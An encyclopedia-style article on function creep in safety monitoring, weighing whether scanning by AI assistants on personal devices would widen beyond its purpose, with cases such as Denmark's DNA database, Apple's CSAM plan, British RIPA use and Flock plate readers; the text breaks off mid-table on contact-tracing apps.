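# Function creep in safety monitoring by AI assistants on personal devices

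## What function creep is, and what an assistant on a device can observe

Function creep is the gradual expansion of a technology beyond the purpose for which people first accepted it. Scholars of law and surveillance mostly apply the term to systems that hold or analyse personal data, such as police databases and camera networks. The American Heritage Dictionary gives the example of using Social Security numbers as general identification.

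The same worry applies to safety monitoring, the automatic checking of what people write, store or do for signs of serious harm. Companies and governments usually introduce such checks to address one narrow harm, such as child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or credible threats of violence. Most checks have run on companies' own servers and covered what users uploaded or sent. AI assistants on phones, computers and wearables can now read the screen, open files and use the microphone and camera, so a monitor built into an assistant could observe far more of a person's life than one inside a single app. People disagree about whether such monitoring would stay limited to the harm that first justified it.

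### The definition, and an objection to it

The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system. His paper *The concept of function creep* (2021) was the first on the concept itself, though hundreds of publications use the term every year.

A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, which is less than everything it could do. A digital-ethics glossary entry on *function creep* gives the example of a hammer, which can crush a skull but whose function is to hit nails. "Transformative" means a change in kind. Faster searches in a police database would not qualify, but searches for a new class of suspect might. "Imperceptibly" means the change happens through steps that each look like a little more of the same. The change is "contestable" because people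 who noticed it could reasonably object. Koops distinguishes function creep from innovation on this ground, because the concern comes partly from the change itself and partly from the failure to acknowledge that it needs discussion. Calling a change function creep is therefore a criticism and a call for debate, but not proof that the new use is bad.

Arif Kornweitz objects to this way of thinking, and names Koops as an example of it, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. He says the "standard view" assumes that a system has a clearly defined purpose and that creep is an exception. He argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so creep is the "modus operandi" of such systems. For example, a company can take software that controls who enters a building and use it to record attendance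 or check whether workers are wearing masks.

He adds that a possible new use can do harm before anyone adopts it. The UN World Food Programme keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would retaliate against them because they might now seem to be supplying data to American agencies. The Programme said that Palantir had no access to the personal data, and the database worked as before.

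Kornweitz is persuasive that systems are often put to new uses. Software is easy to redirect, so anyone judging a new monitor should expect somebody to propose further uses for it. This is less persuasive as a reason to give up the definition, because a change can be routine without anyone having discussed it. His stronger objection is about power, since whoever owns a system usually gets to say what its proper activity was. Safety monitors are a slightly easier case than most, because the company or government that introduces one normally has to name the harm it is meant to prevent.

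### Creep and open extension

For monitoring, function creep can be defined more simply as a change in the use of a system beyond the purpose that justified it, without a new decision of the same weight as the original. The last condition excludes extensions that a legislature or company decides on openly. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) likewise describes function creep as expansion without an explicit decision.

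Denmark's police DNA database went through both, as *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) describes. The database opened in 2000 for a limited set of serious crimes, such as homicide, sexual assault and arson, after six years of political debate in which burglary had never come up. That autumn, police on the island of Bornholm, which had a burglary problem, noticed that although they could not register burglars, the law let them register unidentified DNA from any crime scene. A new laboratory technique could draw a profile from the saliva on a cigarette butt. When the police later charged someone with burglary, they compared that person's DNA with the stored traces. An early match led to 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts took up the practice, and by 2004 unidentified profiles from burglaries outnumbered all other profiles combined. In 2005 the Danish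 parliament agreed to let the police register burglars and most other people charged with imprisonable offences.

Until 2005 this was function creep, because parliament had made the original choice but a local police force had made the new one. Parliament's 2005 vote was an open extension, but by then the practice already supplied most of the database's contents.

A legislature's vote does not always settle whether a change is function creep. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi, in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), follows Swedish surveillance law from a 1970s act that allowed preventive phone tapping of foreigners whom Sweden wanted to deport but could not. The act usually applied to no more than three people a year, and in the late 1980s a parliamentary committee called further exceptions "out of the question". In 2007 the government gave the Security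 Service a much wider power and cited the old act to argue that this was not unprecedented. Naarttijärvi counts such reforms as function creep, although each went through the legislature. That fits Koops's emphasis on acknowledgement. It also suggests that a decision is not "of the same weight" as the first if the legislature passes a large change as a routine one, because the change has not received the same scrutiny.

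### Six ways a monitor can widen

The scope of a monitor has six parts. Each can widen while the other five stay where they were.

| Part of scope | Everyday example of widening |
| --- | --- |
| The harm sought | A shop installs cameras against theft, then uses them to catch staff who take long breaks |
| The threshold for acting | A speed camera that triggered fines at 10 km/h over the limit now triggers them at 3 |
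| The people covered | Parents who track a young child's phone ask the babysitter to install the tracker too |
| The data examined | An employer that checks email for leaked documents starts checking chat messages |
| Who receives the result | A database of prescriptions, built for doctors, becomes open to the police |
| What the recipient does with it | A car insurer that used driving data to give discounts uses it to cancel policies |

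The prescription example is real. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes how American prescription-monitoring programmes began as tools for prescribers and how state laws later opened them to law enforcement. The data stayed the same and only the recipient changed. Because those laws explicitly authorised the access, the case also shows that scope can widen by open decision. An observer can see that scope has widened, but whether this was function creep depends on how it happened.

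The harm and the threshold are easy to confuse. Psychological research on "concept creep", Nick Haslam's term for the expansion of ideas of harm, helps distinguish them. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes this expansion as horizontal when an idea extends to new kinds of case and vertical when it extends to milder ones. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The term has since spread horizontally to offices and the internet, and vertically to acts that are unrepeated or unintended. A monitor for bullying could widen in both directions without anyone editing its statement of purpose.

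Naarttijärvi calls lowering the threshold "safeguard rollback" rather than function creep, because the purpose of the surveillance stays largely the same while the protections around it weaken. Sweden's 2007 act at first required "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit a serious crime. The security service found this hard to satisfy, and since 2015 a "significant risk" has been enough, with a still lower threshold for people linked to a dangerous organisation. He thinks such changes attract less public interest because they are technical. Treating the threshold as part of scope makes them harder to overlook, whether they are called function creep or safeguard rollback.

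### The monitoring pipeline

A monitor works in stages: sensing, detection, human review, decision, action and retention. One example is a photo-storage service that checks uploads for CSAM.

Sensing is the capture of data. The user uploads a photo, and a readable copy reaches the company's server.

At the detection stage, software judges whether the photo belongs to the targeted category. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a report by 14 computer-security specialists, describes the two main methods. Hash matching compares a short fingerprint of the file (a hash) with a list of fingerprints of known files. Photo services use "perceptual" hashes, which still match when a copy has been slightly altered, for example by resizing or re-encoding. Child-protection bodies keep the lists so that companies don't have to store illegal images themselves. The American one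 is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). A classifier is a model that has learned from examples to judge whether new content belongs to a category, such as nudity or threats. It can flag a picture that nobody has catalogued, and it is usually the better method for text. Both methods produce false alarms, cases that the monitor flags although the harm is absent.

An operator widens a hash-matching system by adding entries to its list, and a classifier by adding training examples or lowering the cut-off score. Users would have trouble noticing either change, because operators often keep lists and models secret to prevent evasion. Scheffler and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of research on moderating encrypted services, point out that this secrecy means users cannot readily verify that a system looks only for what its operator says.

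After detection, an employee or contractor may look at the flagged photo. In the decision stage, someone applies a rule to determine whether to dismiss the finding, remove the photo, close the account, or tell the authorities. A company's referral threshold is its rule for passing a user's data to the police without being asked. For CSAM, American law requires providers to report what they find to NCMEC. The company then carries out the decision in the action stage.

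Retention covers what the company keeps afterwards, such as the image, the flag or the reviewer's note, and for how long. It matters because stored data can later be reused for another purpose. Kornweitz cites the legal scholar Paul Bernal's view that there is a risk of function creep whenever someone holds data.

### The same pipeline on a device

End-to-end encryption breaks this pipeline at the first stage, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt the message, and the company that carries it sees scrambled data. Client-side scanning gets around this by checking content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption, for material that someone else has specified.

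In the process Abelson and colleagues describe, a child-protection body supplies the list of hashes, and a routine software update installs it on every device, where the scan runs. Matches go to a server for a second automatic check and possibly to a human reviewer, who may pass them on to the police. Further updates bring new lists. In a variant that the Internet Society (2020) describes, a remote server compares the hashes while the content stays on the device.

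Whether this "breaks" encryption depends partly on what the word means. In TechRadar's *Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026*, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, says its hash-matching proposals "do not recommend services break end-to-end encryption". Robin Wilton of the Internet Society replied that the scanning would then have to happen on the user's side, before encryption. Both statements can be true. Scheffler and Mayer offer a more useful test, full client privacy, which a system meets only if it gives no new information to the service provider or any other third party. A spam filter that shows its results only to the phone's owner meets this test, but a scanner that reports a match to a third party does not, even if the encryption is mathematically untouched.

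The same test separates two terms that advertising tends to conflate. On-device processing is analysis that runs on the user's own hardware, whether or not the result goes elsewhere. A local-only intervention is a warning, blur or block that appears on the device and isn't reported to anyone else. Every local-only intervention relies on on-device processing, but plenty of on-device processing leads to a report. Abelson and colleagues give the distinction less weight than Scheffler and Mayer do, and say their own risk analysis holds whoever the system notifies. They worry that a scanner's use is easy to expand, arguing that only policy limits it to illegal images instead of other material that interests a government, and that only the lack of a software update keeps it from scanning text, voice and video.

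Scanning text on phones also had a practical limit in 2021. Europol, the EU's police agency, was searching text using a list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns, and the same method on every phone would have flagged hunters, gun collectors and novelists. Phones can now run small language models that take account of context, so crude word lists are no longer the only option.

A device-level agent is an AI assistant that can see and act across a phone, computer or wearable, rather than only inside one app. What it can observe depends on the permissions the user and the operating system give it. With access to the screen, it can read whatever the display shows, including encrypted messages, which the device decrypts to display. With access to files, it can open notes and photos that the owner never meant to send. Message histories contain other people's words as well as the owner's. A microphone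 or camera picks up bystanders, and location data shows where the owner sleeps, works and worships.

Some of the analysis can happen on the device. Phones have long run small models locally, for instance to find faces so that the camera can focus, or to listen for the phrase that wakes an assistant. Harder requests often go to larger models on a company's servers, along with the screenshot, document or recording to be analyzed. Other designs send only a score or a fingerprint, or nothing at all. The owner can seldom tell which of these is happening. Wisman (2013), in *Purpose and Function Creep by Design*, raised a related concern about connected household devices, which send data without direct human involvement.

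An assistant needs much of this access for ordinary work, such as finding a booking or answering a message. A company that later wanted to add safety monitoring would therefore mainly need to add detection to data the assistant already reads.

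## Three views of safety monitoring on personal devices

People disagree about what would happen if someone added a safety monitor to an assistant that already reads the screen. Some expect the monitor's scope to grow, whatever its first purpose. Others think monitoring should cover serious harm wherever it occurs, and see nothing wrong with extending it if the decision is made openly. A third group thinks companies and governments can keep a monitor's scope narrow. Much of the argument comes from a debate in 2021 and 2022 about scanning photos and messages on phones, before assistants could do much on a device.

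### The widening view

Abelson and colleagues do not dispute that the images a phone scanner would first look for are plainly illegal, but they predict that "there would be enormous pressure to expand its scope" and that people would struggle to resist it. In the 2024 journal version of their report, they note that Apple appears to have withdrawn the most ambitious parts of the scanning plan they had criticised. They still find no design that would substantially help the police without seriously risking the privacy and security of law-abiding people.

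The simplest mechanism is that extending a monitor costs less than building one. The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, illustrates this with a city considering cameras on its street lamps. In the limited version of the plan, the police erase the recordings every day and do not use face recognition. Of the voters, 20% oppose any cameras, 20% want only the limited version, and 60% would also like face recognition and a permanent archive but would accept the limited version. In each of the two groups that like cameras, 30% think they cost too much. Volokh assumes that a proposal needs about 55% of the vote to pass.

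| Proposal | Supporters | Share of the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Install cameras with the limits | 14% who want only this, plus 42% who want more | 56% |
| Install cameras with face recognition and an archive from the start | The 42% who want the full system and accept the cost | 42% |
| Add face recognition and an archive once the cameras are up | The same 42%, plus 18% who had objected only to the cost | 60% |

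The full system would fail if anyone proposed it at the start, but it passes in two steps even though no voter changes their mind about surveillance. The 14% who voted for limited cameras lose, because their votes made the full system possible. Volokh invented the figures, and he says a different mix of preferences could give a different result. For a real case, he cites the legal scholar Peter Swire on Social Security numbers. The American government introduced them with an assurance that they would not become national identity numbers, but other uses were tempting once it had paid for the numbering system.

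A scanner on a phone would be cheap to extend. Abelson and colleagues point out that Apple's plan required thirty matching photos before anyone at the company looked at an account, and that Apple could lower this threshold as easily as it could add new targets. They also regard expense itself as a protection. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020 and required a demanding warrant application, both of which discourage the police from mass wiretapping.

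Disasters add pressure to weaken whatever protections exist: "Come the next terrorist scare," they write, "a little push will be all that is needed." Swedish law partly fits this pattern. Even after the prime minister, Olof Palme, was murdered in 1986, a parliamentary committee refused to extend the old phone-tapping act to Swedish citizens, a limit Naarttijärvi calls a firewall. That limit began to weaken only after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the later bombings in Madrid and London.

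The pressure can also come from sympathetic causes. Abelson and colleagues expect that courts might order phones to block intimate pictures shared without consent, and that copyright owners might then sue to block pirated material. Because NCMEC also looks for missing children, someone might propose adding face recognition. The 2024 version adds that blocking intimate pictures could reduce the harm to victims. This concession does not weaken their prediction, because a request made for a good reason is harder to refuse.

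Each step also changes what seems normal. Volokh observes that most people have no time to study every policy, so they reasonably treat the existence of a law as some evidence that it is justified. They may then remember a broader justification than the original one. For example, a city might install cameras that photograph only drivers who run red lights. Some residents will conclude that it is acceptable to record people breaking traffic laws, and others that it is acceptable for the government to record anything in a public place. The second group is more likely to support cameras on every street. People also pay little attention to small changes, and journalists seldom cover the sixth or seventh step.

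Naarttijärvi found something similar among Swedish legislators. In the 1960s, phone records showed which numbers someone had called from home. Legislators judged these records much less sensitive than the calls themselves, and they kept repeating this assessment almost word for word after the records could show a mobile phone's location from minute to minute. He calls this a problem of altered affordances, meaning that a legal power stays the same on paper while new technology lets its holder do more with it. The same could happen with an assistant's permission to "check messages" for threats, which once implied a keyword search but today could cover a model that interprets whole conversations.

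Safeguards are also at risk when they hinder the work they limit. In 2008 Sweden let its signals intelligence agency collect data from cross-border fibre-optic cables. After a public backlash, the government promised to keep this work separate from policing. In 2013 it allowed the security service and a national police department to direct some of the collection, provided they received nothing about matters already under criminal investigation. The government later decided that this limit was impractical, because the agency would have to stop reporting on a terrorist plot once the evidence was strong enough to open an investigation. In 2019 it removed the limit and instead barred the police from using the intelligence in criminal investigations. Each change had a practical reason, but together they removed most of the promised separation.

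Finally, other governments are likely to ask for the same capability. According to Abelson and colleagues, the European Union, Australia and Britain already had laws in 2021 that could force companies to retarget their scanning. In countries with weaker legal constraints, Abelson and colleagues expect the targets to include LGBTQ+ content, political activists and rivals of the ruler. They think a company will eventually comply wherever it has substantial sales or staff. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store.

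### The follow-the-harm view

Child-protection groups and British ministers focus on the harm to victims, and regard leaving it undetected as a choice that also harms people. In June 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave Apple and Google three months to stop children sending nude images, and threatened to change the law if they failed. "Standing by is not an option", he said (South China Morning Post, *UK’s Starmer gives Apple, Google 3 months*, 2026). In September the government announced legislation, which aims to tackle grooming, exploitation and abuse "before harm occurs" (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, 2026). Child-safety groups back the plan, while privacy experts warn about scanning (Stanciuc, *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, 2026).

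The case for monitoring on devices depends on where abuse now happens and who can still see it. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) gives a detailed account. Ian Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, though they say the paper is not government policy. End-to-end encryption disables some of the checks that companies run on their servers, so someone who accepted those checks can see a check on the phone as a way to keep an existing protection.

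That protection has been considerable. In 2021 NCMEC sent Britain's National Crime Agency 102,842 reports. After removing those that were incomplete or did not show abuse, the agency passed 20,038 to local police forces, and these reports started or contributed to investigations. That year, British police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people over child abuse offences and safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson caution that they cannot say how many of these outcomes came from company reports.

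They also show why a monitor that only looks for known images would miss much of the problem. They divide online child sexual abuse into seven types:

- children willingly exchanging nude images with each other
- people sharing abuse images in disgust or as a misguided joke
- offenders sharing images with other offenders
- offenders grooming children
- offenders talking to each other in private
- offenders talking in groups
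- offenders paying to direct live abuse over video

A list of known images helps with some harms to children, but grooming happens largely in conversation, and a live video has no earlier copy to match. If the purpose is to protect children, a monitor that expands to text and video examines more kinds of data but still targets the same harm. On this view, a rule confining the monitor to photos would preserve its original method but make it less effective at protecting children.

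The less intrusive alternatives have weaknesses. Levy and Robinson say that many abused children never use the reporting button, because some do not realise until much later that they were abused and others are already under the abuser's control. Companies can also look for suspicious patterns without reading messages, such as a new account that contacts many apparent children and gets many rejections, but that account might just as easily belong to a spammer as to a groomer. Police could do little with a tip that amounts to "Our AI says Person X is probably involved in something dodgy", because a search or an arrest needs evidence.

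There are signs of public support. In September 2021 ECPAT, a network of organisations that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children, surveyed 9,410 adults in eight European countries. More than 75% thought that detecting child sexual abuse on a platform was at least as important as their privacy. ECPAT has a position on the question, and people might answer differently about their own phones, but the result suggests that many users do not put privacy above everything else.

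Critics of AI companies apply similar reasoning to violence. After the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, they faulted OpenAI for not telling the police when it banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier. Their complaint concerns the threshold for referring users to the police and does not require a company to examine more data, since a company that has found a user alarming enough to ban has already intruded on that user's privacy. If the company keeps the finding to itself, potential victims get no benefit from the intrusion.

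People who hold this view can accept that monitoring will widen and still favour it. They can point out that a legislature can extend a monitor openly, after debate, and later restrict it. British ministers have taken their plans to Parliament, where *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* (Nandy, 2026) set out the government's steps towards a safer internet. Even a far-reaching extension is not function creep if Parliament debates it as seriously as it would a new power.

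Volokh gives them a further argument, although he takes slippery slopes seriously. Societies create police forces even though doing so carries some risk of a police state. He calls it "slippery slope inefficiency" when people reject a measure that most of them think is good because some fear what it will lead to. When the measure is meant to protect children, rejecting it leaves the children it would have helped without that help. Volokh adds that refusing a modest measure can provoke a backlash, which might bring about the policy its opponents feared.

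### The narrow-limits view

In August 2021 Apple said it would check photos against a list of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) when users uploaded them to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worried that a government might add other material to the list. The news site 9to5Mac (2021) gave the example of the "Tank Man" photograph from the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which China censors. It quoted Apple's answer: "Apple will refuse any such demands."

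A later version, Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), goes further. It answers "No" to the question of whether governments could force Apple to add other images, and says the company designed the system to prevent this. It also says Apple had refused earlier government demands to weaken users' privacy and "will not accede to any government's request to expand" the system. Apple therefore promised both to refuse such requests and to make them hard to carry out by design.

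The design put several obstacles in the way of such a demand. An image could enter the list only if at least two child-safety organisations in separate jurisdictions had independently submitted it, so a government could not add the Tank Man photograph through a single organisation it controlled. Every iPhone would carry the same list, so Apple could not search for the photograph only in China or only on a few dissidents' phones. If the photograph matched anyway, an Apple employee would check the account before reporting it to NCMEC and would see that the picture was not CSAM. The system also ignored photos that stayed on the phone, so people could avoid it by not using iCloud Photos.

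These obstacles address Volokh's point about cost. In his camera example, the city could keep the system limited by deliberately buying cameras that do not work with face recognition, because voters would then have to pay again for the full system. Apple's design creates similar obstacles, because a government that wanted to use it for censorship would need help from a second organisation abroad, a change to every phone and cooperation from the reviewers.

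Levy and Robinson agree that "mission creep" is a legitimate concern but think it is "relatively simple to fix". They consider several ways a list could be compromised or misused. A government might pressure the people who keep it, or a staff member might tamper with it. A regulator with wider duties might start using it, legally but secretly, to find terrorist images.

Levy and Robinson propose that child-protection charities agree on a single list of abuse images and publish a short value that depends on the whole list. One way to compute this value is a Merkle tree, in which a computer hashes every image, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single value remains. Adding, removing or altering any image changes the final value, so anyone can tell whether two copies of the list are the same. The scanner would refuse to use any list that did not match the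 published value. These steps show that everyone has the same list, but not that it contains only abuse images, so independent auditors would inspect the images. Levy and Robinson admit that no single list exists and that the law currently obstructs such audits, but they think both problems are solvable.

They also rely on the people who review each match. In the usual process, a moderator at the company looks at the image first, then NCMEC, then the national police agency. Even if NCMEC had corrupted the list, the company's moderator would see that the picture was not child abuse. They argue, too, that phones already run software with more power than a scanner would have. An antivirus program can often run any code its maker chooses, and fraud-detection tools sometimes incriminate the device's owner. They see no reason why the risk of interference should be impossible to manage in child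 protection if people have learned to manage it in these programs.

Some monitors do not have to report anything on their own. Levy and Robinson propose a language model that runs entirely on the phone and looks for signs of grooming. If a conversation seems to be becoming dangerous, the phone warns the potential victim and suggests reporting it. The company sees the messages only if the user agrees. A child has little reason to disable a scanner that offers protection, although an offender may disable one on his own phone.

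This is close to a local-only intervention. It has an advantage over a promise not to report, because if a phone has no channel for sending reports, a government that wants them must order someone to build one. But Levy and Robinson would also consider reporting without the user's approval after a highly reliable image match, or when a child seems to be in imminent danger.

The law can also limit function creep. Volokh argues that a constitutional right can make a limited measure easier to pass, because people who fear the next step no longer have to block the first one. For example, someone who would accept warnings about grooming but not reports about political opinions could support the warnings if courts reliably prohibited the reports. On this view, a firm limit helps protect children as well as privacy, because it removes a common reason for rejecting any monitor.

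### Where the views part

The record of past systems should show whether scope widens in practice, but the mechanisms alone do not establish how often it does. In Volokh's example, voters end up with the full camera system only because some of them dislike the expense more than the surveillance. If cost did not matter, and 30% wanted no cameras, 40% wanted limited ones and 30% wanted the full system, the cameras would be installed and stay limited, because the middle group would vote with one side to install them and with the other to keep out face recognition. Sweden's refusal after the Palme murder also shows that a shocking crime does not always lead to wider surveillance. A fair test would have to include monitors that stayed narrow, which get less attention from scholars of function creep.

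The sides would also interpret the same history differently. Someone who wants monitoring to follow harm can call Denmark's 2005 vote on burglars' DNA a democratic decision, while someone who expects widening will call it approval after the fact. An open decision gives much more protection if it comes before the new use, when refusing is still easy, than if it comes afterwards.

Assistants probably strengthen the argument about cost. In Volokh's example, the full system loses the first vote because 18% of voters like it but do not want to pay for cameras. If the city had already installed cameras for another reason, such as managing traffic, the full system would win 60% of the vote immediately. A device-level agent is in a similar position, because its owner has already given it access to messages and files for ordinary tasks. But better models on phones also make Levy and Robinson's grooming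 warnings more practical, because fewer conversations need to leave the device for analysis. Both effects come from the same improvement in technology, so the access and reporting channels that companies give the monitor matter more than its capability.

It is harder to judge whether the gains justify the errors, because both sides lack the same evidence. Levy and Robinson cannot trace convictions to individual reports, and Abelson and colleagues ask the American authorities to publish how many reports lead to investigations, prosecutions and convictions. The two sides also disagree about what counts as an error. Levy and Robinson emphasise that several people check a match before the police act on it. Abelson and colleagues think much of the harm has already occurred by then, because a scanner has searched a private device without any suspicion of its owner, and strangers may have looked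 at innocent pictures.

Technical and legal limits can each hold for a while, but they fail in different ways. Abelson and colleagues doubt Apple's two-jurisdiction rule because governments can collude. They ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same images. Apple could also drop the rule, by choice or under pressure. A technical limit therefore works best when removing it would take a lot of visible work, and worst when it is a setting the company controls.

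Levy and Robinson's audit offers more assurance than a promise, but it suits photo scanning much better than it suits an assistant because it was designed for a list of images. Auditors can inspect every image on the list and confirm that it contains nothing it shouldn't. A language model that judges whether a conversation is dangerous has no such list, and its makers can change what it flags by retraining it or rewriting its instructions. Auditors could test it on thousands of examples and still miss a kind of conversation that it had been set up to find at a government's request.

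Law has a different weakness. Naarttijärvi considers European courts the main limit on government surveillance so far, but notes that they more often examine the safeguards around a power than forbid the power itself. A government can therefore win approval for a monitor because its safeguards are strict, then loosen them one at a time. Courts can stop this only if someone notices and challenges each change.

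## Past cases: monitoring systems that widened and some that did not

Many monitoring systems have run long enough for people to see whether they kept to their original purpose. The examples here come from councils, internet companies, police forces and health ministries. None involves an AI assistant, but they are relevant to the dispute because in each one somebody wanted to use a system already in operation for a new purpose.

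### British councils and the surveillance act

In Britain the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) governs covert surveillance by public bodies. Newspapers, including The Independent in *Councils use Ripa spying powers to perform covert surveillance on the public*, often described it as a law against terrorism and serious crime. By 2008 councils were using it for much smaller matters. The Register (2008) reported that Derby, Bolton, Gateshead and Hartlepool had used it to investigate dog fouling, and that Bolton had also used it to investigate littering. Poole's council suspected a family of cheating on a school application, and officials watched them for three weeks to check that they lived in the catchment area, according to the legal news site Out-Law. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the council had acted unlawfully.

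In 2010, figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch collected from councils showed that 372 of them had run 8,575 surveillance operations in two years, or about one per council per month, according to Statewatch's *The Grim RIPA*. Just under 4.5% of the operations led to a prosecution, according to Index on Censorship's *Newcastle ruled the worst council for surveillance*. A later count by the same group found 26 councils that had spied on dog owners and seven that had looked for breaches of the smoking ban, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Big Brother Watch demands greater transparency on use of RIPA powers*. *A Democratic Licence to Operate*, a 2015 review of British surveillance law, also mentions a test purchase of a puppy in Suffolk.

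A low prosecution rate may mean that councils watched people over trivial matters, or that they closed cases with a warning or found that the suspects did nothing wrong. Durham ran the most operations in The Register's report, with 131. Its spokesman said that almost all concerned traders suspected of selling counterfeit goods, or age-restricted products to children. Big Brother Watch counted the councils that spied on dog owners, not the operations, so dog fouling may have been a small part of the total.

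Whether the law itself widened is also debatable. *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, a guide by the legal-reform charity JUSTICE, explains that the Act covers local government as well as the police and intelligence services. The councils therefore had a legal power, and decided, one operation at a time, that minor offences were serious enough to justify using it. That lowered the threshold far below what the public had been led to expect.

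Publicity partly reversed this. Out-Law reports that the government promised stricter codes of practice and said that councils should not use the powers over dog mess or mistimed rubbish collections. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 then required councils to get a magistrate's approval. Local Government Lawyer's *Campaign group attacks use by councils of private investigators* describes a complaint by Big Brother Watch that public bodies were avoiding the new checks by hiring detectives. Eric Pickles, the minister responsible for local government, responded that councils could now use the powers only for serious crimes. Small cases still appeared in the record. Figures that the Liberal Democrats obtained for a five-year period showed 186 councils using covert surveillance on more than 50,000 days in total. The Independent reports that one council had gathered evidence against people feeding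 pigeons.

### New lists for old tools

Companies adopted hash matching to find copies of known child sexual abuse material. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar system for terrorist images and videos, with a shared database of hashes. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which the four companies founded the following year, took over the database. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) cites the database as mission creep that has already happened, because a technology built to find abuse images was extended to terrorist content.

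The companies made the change openly, and they copied the method without altering the child-protection lists. But no legislature or court made the decision, and terrorism is harder to define than CSAM. A picture of child abuse is illegal in almost any setting, while the same clip of an execution can be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another. EFF complains that nobody outside the Forum oversees the database, so it is impossible to know whether it has overreached. EFF also says that platforms regularly mistake satire, art and documentation of violence for terrorism. The database at first focused on groups that the United Nations lists as terrorist. In July 2021 the Forum said it would add other material, including attackers' manifestos.

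A British court similarly extended the use of a blocking system. In 2004 BT, the country's largest internet provider, introduced Cleanfeed, which stopped its customers from opening web pages on a list of CSAM kept by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity. Several film studios later asked the High Court to make BT use the same technology to block Newzbin2, a members' site that helped people find pirated films. In July 2011 the judge, Richard Arnold, ruled for the studios over BT's objections, partly because BT already had a working system and did not claim that using it would cost too much. This is close to Volokh's point about cost, since a court would have found it harder to order BT to build Cleanfeed from nothing.

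The ruling changed the kind of harm being targeted, and other rights holders followed. Courts ordered providers to block more piracy sites, and in 2014 Arnold extended the remedy to websites selling counterfeit luxury goods. This extension had a weaker legal basis. Parliament had specifically allowed such orders for copyright but not for trade marks, so Arnold relied on the court's general power to grant injunctions. Each extension still followed a public hearing where the provider could oppose it, although ordinary users have little say in a hearing between film studios and an internet provider.

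### Licence-plate readers and immigration enforcement

The best-documented recent case involves Flock Safety, an American company that sells cameras for reading the number plates of passing cars. It markets them mainly to small towns, as a way to solve crimes such as carjackings and to find missing people. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that local police were searching the network on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which had no formal contract with Flock. The network then covered more than 5,000 communities.

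Officers enter a reason when they run a search, and some entered immigration, although no legislature or company announcement had changed the system's purpose. Police forces in Virginia said they would not use their cameras for immigration enforcement, but they had connected them to a national network that outside agencies could search. The Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism found almost 3,000 searches in 12 months containing terms such as "ICE" or "deportee", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. S.T.O.P., an anti-surveillance group, and LatinoJustice PRLDEF reported that police in New York gave reasons such as "Immigration (civil/administrative)" when searching for drivers they did not suspect of any crime. Police were now using the system to look for breaches of immigration rules as well as crime, and a federal agency received results.

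Immigration searches can be a tiny share of all searches. Between December 2025 and early January 2026, more than 3,000 agencies ran over 733,000 searches on the cameras of a single Texas school district, The Independent reports. Thirty of those agencies cited immigration in 620 searches, fewer than one in a thousand. The true number may be higher, because S.T.O.P. found that some New York officers gave vague reasons or none. The number of outside agencies with access is also striking, given that the cameras belong to a school district.

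Flock Safety denies working with ICE. Its *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) says that ICE has no direct access and that customers own and control their data. This is compatible with the searches, because customers ran them. The Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026) reported in August that ICE had signed cooperative agreements with police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, which gave it indirect access to the data.

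By then there was a second route that required no search. Flock's cameras can compare each plate with FBI "hotlists" of, for example, stolen vehicles and missing people. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) found that one of the lists in use across the country targets immigrants on behalf of ICE. A federal agency can widen what a town's cameras look for by adding entries to a hotlist, much as an operator widens a hash-matching system.

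Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) describes cities giving up their cameras as the Trump administration's immigration crackdown escalated. Virginia law has restricted data sharing since July 2025. A town that gives up its cameras stops collecting new data, but other towns' cameras can still record its residents.

### Three designs for tracing contacts

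Within about a year during the Covid-19 pandemic, governments and companies built several phone systems to find people who had been near an infected person. The systems had nearly the same purpose but stored different data, and police in more than one country wanted that data, so comparing the systems is close to an experiment.

| | TraceTogether (Singapore) | Exposure Notifications (Apple and Google) | Luca (Germany) |
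| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the phone recorded | Encrypted identities of users nearby | Random numbers from phones nearby | Visits to restaurants, bars and events |
| Who could put names to the record | The health ministry | No central body | The local health office, with the venue's consent |
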